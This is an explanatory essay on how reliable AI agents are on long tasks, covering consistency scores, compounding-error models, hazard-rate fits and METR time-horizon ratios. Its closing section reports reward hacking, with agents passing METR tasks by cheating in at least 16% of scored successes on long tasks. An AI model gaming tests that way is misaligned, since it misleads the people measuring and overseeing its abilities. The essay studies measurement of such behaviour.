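Robustness makes up another third of the score and is already close to its maximum, between 0.84 and 0.99 for every agent. It can't rise much further, which makes overall progress look slow. High robustness can also hide low consistency in the overall score. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 scores 0.61 for consistency, 0.80 for predictability and 0.95 for robustness, which average to 0.79 even though the agent often fails to repeat its own successes.

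Consistency has its own flaw as a measure of progress, because weak agents can score well by failing every time. The least accurate agent in the tracker has an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than GPT-5.5's 0.71. Princeton University's *Consistency on GAIA* shows the same pattern in what appear to be older results, where the three most consistent agents answered only 20% to 35% of questions correctly. A model that goes from always failing a task to solving it half the time has improved, but its consistency on that task drops from 1 to 0. Some of the flat trend may therefore come from models that have only partly mastered the tasks.

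The finding on discrimination is the hardest to explain away because discrimination doesn't follow from accuracy, has room to improve, and hasn't improved on GAIA. The measurement depends on asking agents how confident they are, and the PREreview reviewer points out that the wording of the question can change the answer. Rabanser and colleagues defend the method on the grounds that ordinary customers can't inspect the models' internal workings. Other ways of spotting likely failures, such as having a separate model check the work, might do better.

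### Evidence from other tests

The researchers call their findings tentative, and two benchmarks are a narrow basis for a general claim. They used only one scaffold for each benchmark, although retries, fallback plans and human approval checkpoints are among the main ways companies make agents dependable. They plan to test commercial scaffolds such as Claude Code. The tracker still lists the same 15 models and has no result for Claude Opus 4.8 or any later model.

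Some other tests from 2026 also repeat each task. *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*, by the AI-data company Toloka, reports results for 18 models on routine office tasks. GPT-5.5, at its highest reasoning effort, did best, solving 52% of the tasks on all five runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 36%, and most of the models below the leading group scored under 20%. Under the most generous scoring, GPT-5.5 reached about 60%. This suggests that it missed most of the remaining tasks because it could not do them at all, and a smaller share because it was inconsistent. Toloka designed the test itself and sells services to AI developers, so independent confirmation would be useful.

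Arachne's commentary *AI's Reliability Gap* cites many new benchmarks that test reliability in some form, from whether agents write secure code to whether they know when to ask the user for help. It concludes that nearly all of them support the Princeton researchers' concerns. The benchmarks do make it harder to dismiss unreliability as peculiar to GAIA and τ-bench. But a benchmark can show that agents are unreliable today without showing how fast they are improving, and the forecasts disagree about the speed.

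The researchers are unsure whether general methods, such as reinforcement learning and giving models more computation for each answer, will improve every dimension of reliability together, or whether each will need its own painstaking work. Because calibration and compliance have improved, they think AI companies may have trained for those two deliberately, though the companies don't publish enough about their training to confirm it. If they did, consistency and discrimination might also improve quickly once companies train for them, and a company that wants agents to do research unsupervised has good reason to try.

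The tests also involve only short tasks. The researchers limited each GAIA run to ten minutes and each τ-bench run to five, and they leave the question of how errors build up over hours or days of work to future studies.

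## Do small errors add up to certain failure on long tasks?

Forecasts of automated AI research concern projects of weeks or months with thousands of steps. A simple formula suggests that an agent which is slightly unreliable at each step will almost certainly fail at such a project. Suppose each step goes wrong with probability e, the result of one step has no bearing on the next, and the agent can never repair a mistake. It gets through the first step with probability 1 − e, through the first two with probability (1 − e)², and through all n steps with probability

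(1 − e)ⁿ

An agent that succeeds at 95% of steps therefore completes only 60% of ten-step tasks. On longer tasks its chances drop quickly:

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

People can draw opposite conclusions from this table. At any error rate above zero, the agent will almost always fail if the task is long enough. But if the error rate falls to a tenth, the agent can handle tasks ten times as long with about the same success. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would look trivial on a test of single steps, but it lets the agent complete 1,000-step tasks about as often as it used to complete 100-step ones.

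### LeCun's case against language models

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University (NYU) who was then also at Meta, concluded that small errors do add up to failure. In March 2023 he brought a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed" to a debate at NYU. An *autoregressive* model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs always go wrong"), a page of Japanese notes, reproduces posts in which LeCun describes a tree of all the correct answers to a question. If each token has probability e of leaving the tree, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. He wrote that training can make e smaller but can't eliminate the problem, and that solving it would require a model that doesn't generate text this way. *Objective-Driven AI*, a set of notes on a talk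 he gave at MIT later that year, describes his alternative, a system that predicts how the world will change and chooses the actions that best serve its goal.

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, points out that the algebra is correct, so the argument depends on whether real errors are independent and permanent. According to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025), LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. Fridman asked whether a model's training might pull it back towards the truth after a mistake.

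The tree image assumes that errors are permanent, because text that has left the tree can't return to it. But a model can write down a wrong intermediate result, correct it two lines later and still give the right answer. Either that text left the tree and leaving isn't fatal, or it never left and e is much smaller than the rate of visible mistakes. A reply in *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* adds that the probabilities of sequences diverge almost automatically as the sequences get longer, and that this doesn't by itself make the text incoherent or untrue.

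Very long runs also count against the argument. In Vending-Bench, a test in which an agent manages a simulated vending-machine business, runs can exceed 20 million tokens. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, reports that capable models make a profit in most runs. If every token had the same chance of ruining the business, success in more than half of runs that long would require that chance to be less than about one in 29 million. The models surely make mistakes far more often than that, so nearly all of their mistakes must be harmless or repairable. LeCun's formula can still fit such a result if e is small enough, but nobody could have predicted that value of e from how often a model writes something wrong.

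### An agent's half-life

The formula is more plausible for larger steps. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied it to METR's time horizons. He measured a task by the minutes it takes a skilled human, and assumed that the agent has the same chance of failing in each of those minutes, provided it hasn't failed already. This chance is the *hazard rate*. A radioactive atom also has a constant hazard rate, which is why radioactive materials have half-lives. Ord's agents would have them too, and an agent's half-life would be its 50% time horizon. If that horizon is T₅₀, the chance of completing a task of length t is

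S(t) = 0.5^(t ÷ T₅₀)

Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. If an agent has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. This helps explain what a time horizon means, and why an agent might be able to do an eight-hour task but not a 16-hour one, even though it could presumably do eight hours of work and then eight more.

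The horizon for any other success rate p follows from setting S(t) equal to p:

T_p = T₅₀ × (ln p ÷ ln 0.5)

The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, because a task made up of three stretches of work, each with an 80% chance of success, has a 0.8³, or 51%, chance of success overall. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, the 99% horizon about 1/70 and the 99.9% horizon about 1/700. Each additional nine of reliability divides the horizon by about ten.

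Ord found that this curve fitted METR's data roughly as well as METR's own S-shaped curve, though it has one adjustable number instead of two. He called the evidence only suggestive because he hadn't done a formal comparison. For the best model at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the measured 80% horizon was about a quarter of the 50% horizon, not far from the third that the curve predicts. He thought the fit suggested that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them can mean failing the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

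METR's human testers did better on long tasks than a constant hazard rate would predict. About half of them succeeded at tasks of an hour and a half, which would imply about 6% at 12 hours, but more than 20% succeeded. Ord suggested that people may be better at repairing their mistakes, or that the testers may have differed in ability. If they did, weaker testers would fail more often as tasks got longer, and most successes on long tasks would come from stronger testers.

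The same thing can happen with tasks. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and four hours on the other, easier half. It completes 28% of four-hour tasks and 13% of eight-hour tasks. Almost three quarters of its attempts fail in the first four hours, but only a little over half of the remaining attempts fail in the next four. Its hazard rate appears to fall even though it is constant on each task.

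Tasks do seem to differ this much, since the GPT-5 agent from the first section got the same result every time on about two thirds of the tasks near its 50% horizon. Much of the apparent chance of failing per minute is therefore the chance that a task contains something the agent can't do. Ord's half-life may still predict success on a new task of a given length, but it is little help in predicting the result when the agent tries the same task again.

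### Falling hazard rates

In January 2026 Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data without assuming that the hazard rate is constant, and within weeks Ord accepted that his own hypothesis was probably wrong. As Ord explains in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), Hamilton used the next simplest curve in the statistics of survival, the Weibull curve:

S(t) = exp(−(λt)^k)

λ stretches or shrinks the whole curve, and k determines how the hazard rate changes. When k is 1, the hazard rate is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's. The hazard rate rises when k is above 1, as it does for ageing machines, and falls when k is below 1. Hamilton's estimates for AI agents cluster around 0.6, so the hazard rate drops by about a quarter each time the length doubles. His estimate for humans is about 0.37, which means a drop of about a third.

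A curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well as the same curve without it, so a better fit alone would have been weak evidence. Ord was persuaded because k was significantly below 1 for every model.

Consider an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours. Under a Weibull curve, its 99% horizon is

12 hours × (ln 0.99 ÷ ln 0.5)^(1/k)

The fraction in brackets is 0.0145. With k = 1, the result is about 10 minutes. With k = 0.6, raising the fraction to the power 1/0.6 gives 0.00086, so the 99% horizon is about 37 seconds. The chance of completing a 24-hour task is 0.5^(2^k), which is 25% with a constant hazard rate and 35% with k = 0.6. The table adds the human value of k, for a person with the same 12-hour horizon:

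| | Constant hazard (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | Humans (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% horizon | 10 minutes | 37 seconds | half a second |
| 50% horizon | 12 hours | 12 hours | 12 hours |
| Success at 24 hours | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Success at 120 hours | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

Hamilton's correction makes agents look better on tasks beyond their 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones. This weakens the claim that long tasks are hopeless, but strengthens the concern that an agent with a long 50% horizon may still be unreliable on short tasks. Under the correction, such an agent's 99% horizon would need about ten doublings to reach 12 hours, compared with about six under a constant hazard rate.

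As models improved over the years, λ shrank a lot while k hardly changed. Their horizons therefore grew by the same factor at every success rate, and the ratio between the 50% and 99% horizons stayed the same. Ord had expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a k closer to that of humans, because its 50% horizon was very long and its 80% horizon only average. Its estimated k was close to that of other agents, which puzzled him, and he suspected there was too little data on any single model.

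The 37 seconds should not be taken literally, because the same calculation implies that a skilled person with a 12-hour horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks of half a second, which is absurd. METR's curve also fits the data slightly better than the Weibull. Ord reports that METR's curve gives a 99% horizon about 20 times as long, which would be roughly 12 minutes here. He slightly favours the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he mainly concludes that 99% horizons are "deeply uncertain".

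The title of his note also slightly overstates what the data show. METR records whether an agent completed a task, and Hamilton's curve compares tasks of different lengths. A falling hazard rate could mean that an agent that gets through the first hour has understood the problem and is now less likely to fail. It could also mean that long tasks contain more routine work per hour, or that the tasks differ in difficulty, as in the example above. Distinguishing between these explanations requires examining what happens during individual runs.

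### What happens after the first mistake

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, watched errors accumulate step by step. They wanted a task in which a model could not fail through bad planning or missing knowledge, so they gave it a list of common five-letter words, each with a number from −99 to 99, and had it keep a running total. On each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it. Nearly all the models did the first step almost perfectly. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. (It had to answer without writing out any reasoning.)

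The simple formula assumes that accuracy per step stays the same, but in these runs it fell as the task went on. Perhaps the growing record of earlier turns made the task harder, or perhaps the models were imitating their own mistakes, since much of their training consists of continuing a text with whatever is most likely to come next. To test this, Sinha and colleagues replaced the record with an artificial one that contained a chosen share of wrong totals, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were nearly perfect when the record had no errors. Models made more new errors as the share of wrong totals in the record increased. The researchers call this *self-conditioning*, and making models larger did not eliminate it.

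Models that reason before answering did not have the problem. At turn 100, the thinking versions of Qwen3 were equally accurate whether their earlier answers were all right or all wrong. This may be because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. The researchers also suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing the task, weakens its tendency to continue existing patterns.

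Self-conditioning can't explain a model's first mistake, because the model has made no earlier mistakes to condition on. If that first mistake ruins the task, self-conditioning has no effect on the outcome. It matters on tasks that can survive a few errors, because it makes the model less likely to recover from them.

Something similar happens on more realistic tasks. The researchers read other people's notes on failed runs and estimated that the agent was repeating or building on its own earlier mistakes in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on the shopping benchmark WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks. They admit that such judgements are subjective. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes how early mistakes carry forward when agents work with data. An agent leaves out a filter or uses the wrong column early on, then treats the resulting table as correct.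 When something looks odd, it patches the latest step instead of going back to check its assumptions, so the final report can be consistent but wrong.

The optimistic half of Sinha and colleagues' paper concerns the first mistake. Under the simple formula, a model with accuracy p per step has a horizon, at success rate s, of

H = ln s ÷ ln p

At s = 50%, this gives 69 steps for a model that is 99% accurate and 693 for one that is 99.9% accurate. The researchers then asked thinking models to add up many numbers in a single turn, to find the longest sum each could get right at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 reached 2,176 steps, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would require about 99.99% accuracy per step and Claude's about 99.95%. That difference of 0.04 percentage points, which few short tests would detect, would make GPT-5's horizon five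 times as long as Claude's.

A spreadsheet could do the sum, and Sinha and colleagues say that doing it well is necessary but not sufficient for long real tasks. Still, the exercise shows why progress on short tests can seem to stall while time horizons keep doubling.

They tried several simple fixes, with mixed results. Deleting old turns from the record helped, but only because a running total depends on nothing except the latest figure. When they told models to recheck their earlier totals at each turn, one family of models improved at first and then ran out of room for text, while the thinking models barely improved and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes in the check. Taking a majority vote among several answers helped only slightly.

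### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports much better results from voting. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. In earlier experiments, leading models could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks, but their success rate collapsed soon after that. A model that chose 99.9% of moves correctly would make about a thousand errors on the 20-disk version.

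The researchers, most of them at the Cognizant AI Lab, used GPT-4.1 mini, a small non-reasoning model, and made a new call for every move. Each call included only the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returned the next move and the new position, which the software passed to the next call. No call included a long record of earlier moves, so the model had no old mistakes to imitate.

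For each move the software collected several answers and accepted one only when it was three votes ahead of every other. Suppose a single answer is right with probability p and, in the worst case, all the wrong answers agree with each other. The right answer then wins by a margin of k votes with probability

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)^k)

If p is 99.9%, roughly the accuracy they measured, a margin of one vote leaves an error rate of one in a thousand, a margin of two about one in a million, and a margin of three about one in a billion. With a margin of three, a run of a million moves should be free of errors about 99.9% of the time, and the actual run was. The margin needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task of a trillion steps would need a margin of about five.

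These figures depend on votes being independent, and some weren't. In the first two rounds, both answers for the same move were wrong much more often than the one or two times expected by chance, and one move took 18 rounds to settle. The researchers had noticed that confused answers tended to be very long or badly formatted, so the software discarded those unread and asked again. This removed many of the shared errors. Voting among Sinha and colleagues' models probably helped less because all the votes on a turn came from the same long and possibly faulty record, although the two experiments also used different models and tasks.

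The result refutes the claim that language models must fail at long tasks because they have some error rate at every step. But the researchers gave the system a correct strategy and defined each step. The position of the disks contained all the information each call needed, and it was easy to tell whether two answers were the same move. A month of software development has none of these features. Someone has to decide what the steps are, and two good engineers might divide the work differently without either being wrong.

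Voting also works only if the right answer is more common than any wrong one. If the model understands an instruction correctly only 40% of the time and all its misreadings agree, requiring a three-vote lead lowers the chance of a correct decision to 23%, and a larger required lead would lower it further. Meyerson and colleagues had some promising early results multiplying large numbers with a version in which the system also divides up the task, but they leave open whether most important problems can be divided this way.

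### What survives of the argument

Chen and colleagues call independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". One study they survey found signs of strain in coding agents' runs before the failure, which shouldn't exist if failure is random. Another, of 16,758 recorded runs, found that capable agents often located the right code and then failed. In Vending-Bench, every model had some runs in which it fell into a "meltdown" loop and rarely recovered. These meltdowns had no clear connection with how full the model's memory was. *World Model Science* (2026) likewise finds that errors depend on earlier errors and come in cascades, and that the largest cascade grew from a size of 7 to 490 as runs got longer.

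When errors cluster, more runs finish without any, even if the error rate per step stays the same. Suppose 100 runs of ten steps each contain 50 errors, an error rate of 5%. If the errors fall at random, about 60 runs have none. If they come in bursts of five, they affect only ten runs and the other 90 have none. But the failed runs are much worse when errors cluster, and the success rate doesn't show this.

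An agent is much more likely to finish a long task if it can repair its mistakes. If it notices and fixes a share r of them in time, the chance of a fatal error at each step drops from e to e × (1 − r). With a 5% error rate, a 100-step task succeeds 0.6% of the time without repair, 61% if the agent fixes nine mistakes in ten, and 95% if it fixes 99 in 100. Agents seem to be weakest at noticing their mistakes. *ReflectPO* (2026), which proposes a way to train agents to reflect and recover, cites a benchmark on which they were worse at detecting and repairing their own errors than at recognising errors from outside. A good external check, such as a set of software tests, can partly make up for this weakness.

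Even with repair, the chance of success falls exponentially with task length as long as e and r stay the same. I think LeCun is right that an agent with a fixed chance of fatal error per step will fail on a long enough task, however good it is. But he was wrong to think that only a different kind of model could overcome that chance. Meyerson and colleagues lowered it as far as they needed by making a few more calls to the same model at each step.

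They could do this because the software settled each move before making it. When an agent sends money to the wrong account or deletes a database that has no backup, it may notice the mistake at once and still be unable to undo it. For such steps, r is close to zero, and the original formula applies unless something catches the error before the agent acts.

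## How far does high reliability lag behind the headline time horizon?

Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025, had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. Headlines usually quote the 50% figure. The 80% figure matters more to someone who wants to use a model's work without checking it, as would a 99% horizon, which METR doesn't publish. If the ratio between these horizons stays the same as models improve, reliable AI follows capable AI by a fixed number of months, which depends on the size of the ratio.

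### Two numbers from one curve

METR sets a task's length from human attempts, typically about four, by taking the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the 228 tasks in the current suite it had no valid times, for example because too few people succeeded, and it used an expert's value instead, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, explain. METR then fits this curve to the results of the agent's runs:

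ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes people time t, α reflects the agent's general ability, and β is how steeply its chances fall as tasks get longer. At 50% success the left side is 0, and at 80% it is ln 4, or about 1.39. The ratio between the two horizons is therefore

T₅₀ ÷ T₈₀ = 2^(1.39 ÷ β)

The ratio of a model's 50% horizon to its 80% horizon depends only on the slope of the curve relating success to task length. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 5.5 times its 80% horizon, which means that each doubling of a task's length multiplied its odds of success by about 0.57.

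In January 2026 METR replaced its old suite of 170 tasks with the current one, so the table marks which suite each figure comes from. The ranges are the confidence intervals METR (2026) published with the new suite. The 80% values for o3 and GPT-5 are in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a discussion thread on the forum LessWrong.

| Model | Suite | 50% horizon | Range | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
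| GPT-4 | new | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min | 37 s | 5.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | old | 56 min | 28 to 94 min | 15 min | 3.7 |
| o3 | old | 1 h 32 min | 48 min to 2 h 45 min | 20 min | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | old | 2 h 17 min | 1 h 8 min to 4 h 41 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | old | 4 h 49 min | 1 h 50 min to 21 h 8 min | 27 min | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | new | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min | about 42 min | 7.6 |
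| Claude Opus 4.6 | new | 14 h 30 min | see below | 1 h 3 min | 13.8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | new | at least 16 h | no reliable upper limit | 3 h 6 min | at least 5.2 |

Some of these figures are uncertain or out of date. The 42-minute figure comes from a comment by METR's Thomas Kwa, who thought he was reading the value for Opus 4.5 but wasn't sure. The figures for Opus 4.6 are the first ones METR published. METR later corrected a curve-fitting mistake, and the 50% horizon is now about 12 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a critical essay from November 2026, puts the 80% horizon for Mythos Preview at four hours.

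Even after the correction, the range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so too few failures remained to show where its ability ends. Lee quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." The 80% horizon is better grounded in data because it falls among shorter tasks that people have actually attempted. METR has human timings for only five of the 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more.

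### Why METR gives no 99% horizon

METR says that to measure a 99% horizon it would need many more tasks, and very short ones, which are harder to design and to time reliably. Even a perfect score on 50 different tasks of about the same length doesn't reliably distinguish a 1% failure rate from a 3% one. An agent that fails 1% of the time would pass all 50 tasks 61% of the time, and one that fails 3% of the time would do so 22% of the time.

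Six runs of one task provide much less information than one run each of six tasks, because runs of the same task tend to agree. Nguyen and Fithian found that every run had the same result for 83% of AI-task pairs. If the runs had been independent, this would have been true for only about 60% of pairs.

A few faulty tasks hardly affect a 50% time horizon, but they can make a 99% horizon impossible to measure. If 2% of tasks reject correct solutions, a perfect agent scores 98% and never reaches 99% at any task length. When METR updated its task suite, it removed 15 tasks and changed 53 others, generally because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or an agent could easily cheat.

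METR's curve also implies a 99% horizon, since the formula works at any success rate. At 99%, the left side is ln 99, or 4.60, which is 3.3 times its value at 80%. The ratio between the 50% and 99% horizons is therefore the 80% ratio raised to the power 3.3, which greatly magnifies any error in the slope. On the old suite, this ratio is about 79 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 280 for GPT-5 and 2,600 for Opus 4.5, so their 99% horizons would be 43, 29 and 7 seconds. That would make Opus 4.5 less dependable on tiny tasks than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much weaker model, so the curve is very likely unreliable this far from the data.

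The choice of curve adds the twentyfold uncertainty that Ord pointed out between METR's curve and the Weibull.

### Are the 80% horizons also wrong?

A LessWrong critique, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argued that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. The argument depends on whether "80% success on one-hour tasks" means an 80% chance of success on a one-hour task of average difficulty or on one picked at random. These can differ a lot. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance on four out of ten one-hour tasks, a 98% chance on three easier ones and a 20% chance on three harder ones. Its chance on a random task is only 67%, because success on the easier tasks is capped at 100% and can't make up for the harder ones.

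The critique's author fitted a statistical model like those examiners use to estimate students' ability and question difficulty together. For the latest AI model, apparently Opus 4.5, it gave an 80% horizon of around 110 minutes on tasks of average difficulty and 5 minutes on random tasks, compared with METR's figure of 42 minutes. The author had assumed that METR was measuring tasks of average difficulty and had therefore overstated what users would experience.

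Kwa replied that METR's method is closer to measuring random tasks. METR fits its curve to every run on every task, so the spread in task difficulty already makes the curve shallower and the 80% horizon shorter. The author accepted that the original description was wrong, but doubted that METR's number corresponds to either definition. Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, had built a similar model and agreed that random tasks are the right standard, but his 80% horizons for recent models were about twice as long as METR's. The two reanalyses therefore differ by a factor of more than fifteen.

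Barry guessed that the critique treats errors in METR's guessed task times as real differences in difficulty. He had heard that only about 60% of METR's guesses were within a factor of three of the measured time, for tasks with both a guess and human timings. A three-hour task labeled as one hour looks like an unusually hard one-hour task. The critique's author agreed that this could explain the difference, and thought that any estimate of 80% horizons currently depends heavily on the analyst's starting assumptions. Barry's explanation seems plausible, which makes a tenfold correction hard to justify. It also means that METR's published 80% horizons could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

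The critique also claims that four growth patterns fit the data from the new suite about equally well: a steady, straight-line rise in ability, which makes time horizons grow exponentially, two accelerating patterns, and one that levels off. The steady pattern reaches a 50% horizon of 125 years in about July 2032, and one of the accelerating patterns reaches it in December 2029. The pattern that levels off almost never reaches one month. Kwa expected steady or slightly accelerating growth to fit the data going back to 2019 best, but when the critique's author added the older models, the four patterns still fitted about equally well.

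### Turning a ratio into months

Suppose the 50% horizon doubles every d months, and the 99% horizon is always shorter by a factor of R. To reach 99% success on tasks of some length, an agent needs a 50% horizon R times that length. The 50% horizon therefore has to double log₂ R more times after it first reaches that length, which takes

lag = d × log₂ R months

If the hazard rate is constant, the 50% time horizon is about 70 times the 99% horizon (R ≈ 70). If the hazard rate falls during a task, as in the Weibull curve for AI agents, R is about 1,160. The 50% horizon doubled every seven months in METR's original trend, and METR's data since 2023 suggest a doubling time of a little over four months.

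| Success rate | R | Doublings | Lag if d = 4 months | Lag if d = 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, as measured for GPT-5 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 10 | 17 |
| 99%, constant hazard | 70 | 6.1 | 24 | 43 |
| 99%, Weibull | 1,160 | 10.2 | 41 | 71 |
| 99.9%, constant hazard | 690 | 9.4 | 38 | 66 |
| 99.9%, Weibull | 54,000 | 15.7 | 63 | 110 |

The lag applies to tasks of a given length, so models become reliable at short tasks long before long ones. A company that wants 99% success on five-minute tasks needs a model with a 50% horizon of about six hours if R (the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 99% horizon) is 70. Opus 4.6 passed that in early 2026. If R is 1,160, the company needs a model with a 50% horizon of about 97 hours, well beyond what METR's suite can measure.

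On this reasoning, the time horizon at high reliability grows as fast as the headline horizon, so the lag between them stays constant, at two to six years for 99% reliability. Even a long lag would therefore only postpone the dates in forecasts of a fast takeover. If growth accelerates, the lag shrinks. For example, with a first doubling of four months and each later one 10% shorter than the one before, the 41-month lag in the table falls to 26 months.

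The ratio between the headline horizon and the high-reliability horizon can stay fixed even if going from 90% to 99% is about as hard as going from 99% to 99.9%. Each additional nine of reliability takes about 3.3 doublings of the time horizon under a constant hazard rate and 5.5 under the Weibull curve. At four months per doubling, that is 13 or 22 months. So people who agree that every nine is equally hard can still disagree about whether each one takes a year or a decade.

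A slow-diffusion forecast needs a further assumption, such as that the 99% horizon grows more slowly than the 50% horizon. If the 99% horizon doubled every five months and the 50% horizon every four, the lag would grow by a month with each doubling of task length. Alternatively, the ratio between the two horizons could be stable on METR's tests but much larger in real work, or progress on the tests might not carry over to real work at the same pace.

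### Has the ratio stayed the same?

METR says that its 50% and 80% trends are very similar, and it expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin thinks the tasks are too contrived to support forecasts about real work, but agrees that the 80% horizons have improved at a similar rate, though from a much lower level.

The 80% horizon shows no sign of falling steadily behind the 50% horizon, though this comparison depends on only two models. The 80% horizon rose about 300-fold, from 37 seconds for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview in spring 2026. That is one doubling every four and a half months, close to METR's estimate of 131 days for the 50% horizon since 2023. In the first table, the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon does rise, from 3.7 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 13.8 for Opus 4.6, but these ratios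 are harder to compare because the 50% horizons are extremely uncertain. No one knows the true ratio for Mythos Preview, which would be 13 if its 50% horizon were 40 hours.

The strongest evidence for a fixed ratio comes from predicting results on tasks not used to fit the curve. METR fits a separate slope for each model, while Barry gave all models the same slope, which forces them to have the same ratio. Nguyen and Fithian repeated this with 26 AIs and found that the shared slope predicted better on 11 of 12 measures. So most of the differences between ratios in the table are probably noise.

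They then improved on the shared slope by dropping the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. METR's tasks hardly get harder for AI as that time rises from two minutes to 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

This matters for the lag because the 99% horizons of current models may well lie in that range. If R is 70, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has a 99% horizon of about 14 minutes. An agent that has become dependable on two-minute tasks should become dependable on 30-minute ones soon afterwards, rather than after the roughly 16 months that four doublings take at the usual pace. However, the flat stretch may only reflect which tasks METR built. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that difficulty could rise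 unusually slowly or steeply on tasks longer than METR's present ones, in which case the lag in months would vary with task length.

Errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people affect the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon less than they affect the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertain timings and for people who failed the tasks, and doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could lengthen or shorten the horizons by a factor of 2.3. If every task takes 2.3 times as long as METR believes, both horizons are too short by that factor and their ratio is unchanged.

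Random errors do exaggerate the ratio, because they mix hard tasks with easy ones at each estimated length, which makes the curve shallower. Kwa thinks correcting for them would steepen the curve and raise the 80% horizon, so the real lag may be somewhat shorter than METR's figures imply.

Reliability has fallen behind the fastest forecasts, even though the ratio has been stable. In August 2025 a user in tdo's thread pointed out that AI 2027's accelerating curve put the 80% horizon at four hours by the end of that year. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was 27 minutes on the old suite, and METR's figure for Mythos Preview the following spring was still slightly under four hours.

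Some evidence suggests a similar gap outside METR's tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents succeeded on 46% of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, and *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses the company's data to calculate an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. Together, these figures suggest that the 50% horizon is very roughly ten times the 80% horizon, which is within the range in METR's table, though the 16 minutes includes an allowance for ambiguous tasks that the 46% does not.

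### Cheating in the newest results

Both horizons are harder to interpret when models can pass a test without doing the work. METR searches runs for this *reward hacking* with software and by hand, and several people review the suspicious ones. Metavert reports that on tasks longer than eight hours, at least 16% of the runs that the software scored as successes were illegitimate.

It is difficult to decide how to count attempts in which the agent cheats. Suppose an agent attempts ten eight-hour tasks, succeeds honestly on five, cheats on three and fails two. Its success rate is 50% if the cheats count as failures, 80% if they count as successes, and 71% if METR leaves them out. Eight hours could therefore be this agent's 50% horizon or its 80% horizon, depending only on the scoring rule.

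None of the three rules is clearly right. Counting a cheat as a success credits the agent with work it didn't do. Counting it as a failure assumes that the agent couldn't have done the task honestly, and leaving it out assumes that the agent would have done as well on those tasks as on the others. When cheating is rare, the choice makes little difference. But METR published no 80% horizon for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the model's 50% horizon depends on how one counts the cheating, so these results can't show whether the ratio has changed.

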